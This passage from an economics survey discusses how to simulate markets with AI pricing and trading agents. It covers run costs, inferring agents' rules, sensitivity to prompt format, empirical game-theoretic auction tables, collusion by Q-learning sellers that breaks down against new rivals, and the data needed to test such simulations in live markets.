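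Repeating a simulation many times can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a modest simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. A modeller who tries ten values of each of two settings and repeats every combination ten times needs 1,000 runs, which cost $5,000 or $100,000. (Their paper gives half a million dollars for the second figure, which seems to be a slip.) Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each of their main conditions but managed nine, partly because they chose to make each run longer.

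Running the agent is still the best available method for anyone with access to it. Developers and operators have that access, but competitors and academics usually have to guess at the prompt and the private data.

### Inferring rules from market data

An outsider can instead estimate an agent's rule from its past decisions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this for each person and each language model in their experiment. They assumed that everyone forecasts by a rule of the form

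forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × latest price change,

where 60 is the equilibrium price, and found the values of a, b and c that fitted best. Someone with a = 1 and b = c = 0 simply repeats the last price. In the speculative version, the average c for people was 0.67, so after a rise of 3 they added about 2 to their forecasts. In the cobweb-like version, it was zero.

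This method needs records of individual decisions, preferably with what each agent could see at the time, and a good guess about the form of the rule. Even then, it may not produce a usable estimate. When GPT-4 could remember only one round of its own reasoning, its forecasts in the cobweb-like market stayed so far from the price that the researchers couldn't estimate c.

Past data also don't cover every situation. Suppose one shop always matches its rival's price, and another matches it but never goes below 12. If the rival has always charged between 15 and 25, the two shops' records look identical. If the rival then cuts its price to 10, the first shop charges 10 and the second 12. An economist who wants to simulate the entry of a competitor charging less than 15 needs to know how the shops respond to such prices, and the records don't show this.

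Language-model agents write out their reasoning, but it doesn't always match their decisions. In one round of the speculative market, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, then forecast a price 2.5 lower than its previous forecast. That forecast stopped the price from rising, and the bubble burst soon afterwards. A modeller who had inferred the agent's rule from its explanation would have missed the turning point. Newer agents may be more consistent, since GPT-3.5 is an old model and the researchers had set its randomness high. Even so, a modeller should check explanations against decisions before relying on them.

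*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version for financial markets. A modeller would train a neural network on the records of real traders, then simulate many markets in which copies of the network act as traders with different backgrounds and habits. Nobody has yet built this system. The paper sensibly proposes comparing its results with those of traders who bid at random. Random traders achieve nearly all the gains from trade in a double auction, so a simulation that does the same is no evidence that its inferred rules are correct. The simulation would have to do better on something random traders get wrong, such as how often extreme price changes occur.

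### Varying the rules

A modeller who can't find out the agents' rule can try many rules and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. Take the market in which firms move part of the way to their best replies each period. With n firms, it settles if they move less than 4/(n + 1) of the way. Suppose the modeller knows only that the firms move between 20% and 60% of the way. With four firms, the limit is 80%, so the market settles anywhere in that range. With nine firms, the limit is 40%, so the modeller can't tell whether the market settles without a measurement of how far the firms move.

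With language models, the rules to vary include details that look irrelevant, such as the format of a prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, using ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only one point.

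Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should claim no more than their checks can support. A study that suggests a possibility should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt or model. One that recommends a policy needs the most thorough checks, because readers may treat its results as predictions.

A 76-point difference is a serious flaw in a simulation of people, because people presumably don't become far more cooperative when they are described in a table. But if GPT-5.2 agents are going to trade, the difference is a finding about how the market would behave. Their owners will write prompts in many formats, so some agents may cooperate and others cheat even though all the owners want the same thing. To predict the overall result, a modeller would need to know how common each format is, and outsiders don't have that information.

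The length of a run also matters. If del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had stopped the cobweb-like market after 20 rounds, they would have concluded that GPT-4 reaches equilibrium and GPT-3.5 usually doesn't, but both had reached it by round 50. The simulated town's wealth ranks likewise looked fixed only in short runs. Replacing the model also changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured.

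Varying the rules doesn't protect against a rule missing from the list, or against a bias shared by every version of the program, like the one in the Santa Fe market. The wider the range of rules, the fewer conclusions hold across all of it. If the outsider in the example above allows for firms moving anywhere from none to all of the way to their best replies, even the result for four firms no longer holds.

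A regulator may still be able to choose a policy without knowing which rule the traders follow. Brunnermeier suggests that a central bank that can't predict how markets will respond should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose policy A lowers losses by 10 under one plausible trading rule and raises them by 30 under another, while policy B lowers them by 2 under both. The regulator would then choose B. But this works only if the true rule is among those considered, and it can mean giving up a large benefit to avoid an unlikely outcome.

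### Simulating payoffs and solving for equilibrium

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulation to build a payoff table and then finds the equilibrium of that table. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to about 2000. The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates each combination of them many times, and records each participant's average payoff. A strategy can be any program that the simulator can run, so the analyst doesn't need to know how it works.

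Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders and three identical goods, simulating the auctions 10,000 times to estimate average earnings. An auctioneer sells the goods one after another, and the highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Before each sale, a bidder works out how much another good would be worth to it and bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that value.

| What the other two bid | Earnings from bidding 30% | Earnings from bidding 50% | Earnings from bidding 70% |
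|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 70% earns the least in every row, so no bidder who wants to earn more will do it. In the three remaining rows, where each of the other two bidders bids 30% or 50%, bidding 30% earns the most. The only equilibrium is therefore for all three bidders to bid 30%, which earns each of them 51.5.

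The fourth row is close, though. If all three bid 50%, a bidder gains only 0.1 by switching to 30%. If earnings typically vary by 30 from one simulation to the next, an average over 10,000 simulations is uncertain by about 0.3. An error of that size could hide a second equilibrium, in which all three bid 50% and each earns 36.8.

Another weakness is that 30% is the lowest bid in the table. Against two rivals who bid 30%, earnings rise from 28.9 to 44.2 to 51.5 as the bid falls to 30%, but the table doesn't show whether a 20% bid would earn more. Wellman and colleagues also tried 40%, which earned about 50.5, so all three bidding 30% remains an equilibrium with that option added. But the table can only be used to find equilibria among the strategies the analyst included.

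New bidders can also overturn the result. In a version with five bidders, each earns 37.6 if all bid 30%, but one that switches to 50% earns 39.2. The equilibrium from the smaller market no longer holds because a low bid wins less often against more rivals.

The work grows quickly with the number of participants. With three strategies, three identical bidders can form ten combinations and five can form 21, but 20 bidders with ten strategies can form about 10 million. The simulations for *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) took decades of processor time, spread over many machines for about six months, even though the researchers had to restrict the strategies severely.

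Analysts can save work by checking a single candidate equilibrium. To test whether all 20 bidders using the same strategy is an equilibrium, they need only that combination and the nine in which one bidder switches to another strategy. They can also approximate a large market with a small one. Wellman and colleagues cite a study that used four or six players to represent financial markets with up to 216 traders, and found that the errors were small compared with the ordinary variation in those markets.

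For AI agents, each strategy in the table could be a complete agent, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The participants are then the agents' owners, and the equilibrium shows which agents they would keep if each chose the most profitable one. This makes it possible to test the argument that owners will replace software that loses money, provided they notice the losses. But each new model adds a strategy to the table, so the equilibrium may last only until the next release.

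### Trained sellers that meet a new rival

An early experiment with pricing programs shows how easily a simulated result can fail to transfer. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They then matched a seller from one pair with a seller from another. In the simplest case, the two pairs had trained in identical markets, and only the random numbers used in training differed. The collusion index in the table is the average of the two sellers' profit gains (0 at the Nash profit, 1 at the monopoly profit).

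| Rival | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| The partner from training | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| A stranger from an identical market | About 0 on average |
| A stranger with different costs | 72% lower than in training, on average |
| A stranger, with both sellers still learning | Above 0 at first, and fairly high again after a long time |

Sellers that had kept prices high with their training partners lost almost all the extra profit when they faced an unfamiliar seller. Giving them more time didn't help unless they could also learn.

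Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the programs had learned responses that worked only with one particular partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but react quite differently to a price cut. Some pairs returned to the high price from any starting point, while others could get stuck elsewhere. When programs from different pairs were matched, neither had learned to return to high prices with the other.

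A firm could let its program keep learning in the market, but the original training took more than two million periods on average, which is over 200 years at one price change an hour.

The high prices did survive when each program could see only its own last price, which forced the programs to learn simpler patterns that didn't depend on the partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise competition authorities to look for firms that coordinate how they design their software. However, a program that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so poor exploration probably kept these prices high.

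The experiment was also an easy test, because the new rival used the same algorithm in a market with the same buyers and, in the simplest case, the same costs. If results don't hold against a new rival this similar, there is little reason to expect them to hold in a real market, where demand keeps changing and rivals may use better software. In the later study by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, for example, neural networks soon earned more than trained Q-learning programs.

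Language models might transfer better, because they don't learn to price by training with a particular partner. The two copies of GPT-4 in the study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer kept prices high without any joint training. But two copies of one model with the same prompt are too alike to represent unrelated sellers. A closer test would pair sellers that run on different models, with prompts written by people who haven't seen each other's.

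### What a test in a live market would need

No simulation of AI agents discussed so far produced a forecast that researchers then checked in a live market. The German petrol-station study had real prices but not the stations' software. Anthropic's employee market came closer, because the company also ran copies of the market whose results didn't count, but those copies repeated the same market rather than forecasting a different one.

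A proper test would need information from several sources.

| Information | Who has it | Why the modeller needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, tools and settings, with the date of every change | Developer and operator | To run the same agent |
| What the agent saw and remembered before each decision | Operator | To tell a wrong rule from wrong inputs |
| All bids, offers and price changes, including those that led to no sale | Platform | To compare how the market adjusts as well as where it ends up |
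| Which participants are AI agents, and which share a model | Platform and developer | To include the right mix of agents and their shared errors |
| Costs, budgets and owners' instructions | Owners | To calculate the equilibrium and the possible gains from trade |
| Who joined, left or ran out of money | Platform | To check predictions about entry and exit |

The modeller should record the forecast before seeing the outcome, as Farmer's team did with the UK economy, and compare its accuracy with that of simpler forecasts, such as an equilibrium calculation and the assumption that prices won't change. If the simulation's forecast is no more accurate than these, the simulation has added nothing useful, even if it copied the agents well.

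Model updates are a good opportunity to test a simulation's predictions. Suppose a developer moves half of the shops that use its pricing agent to a new version in March and the rest in April. In February, a modeller runs both versions in a simulated copy of the market and predicts that the new one will lower prices by 4%. If prices in March fall by 5% in the first group and by 1% in the second, the 4-point difference matches the prediction. The two groups should be similar. They also shouldn't compete for the same customers, because price cuts by the first group would then lower prices in the second.

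Academics are unlikely to get all this information, since prompts and costs are trade secrets and the agents' records may contain customers' private data. A large platform that uses its own pricing agents already has most of it and could run the test itself. Competition authorities could demand the rest, as Calvano and colleagues proposed for pricing software, but they would have to ask operators to keep old versions and records, because nobody can rerun the agent that set last year's prices once its developer has withdrawn the model and its operator has deleted the prompts.
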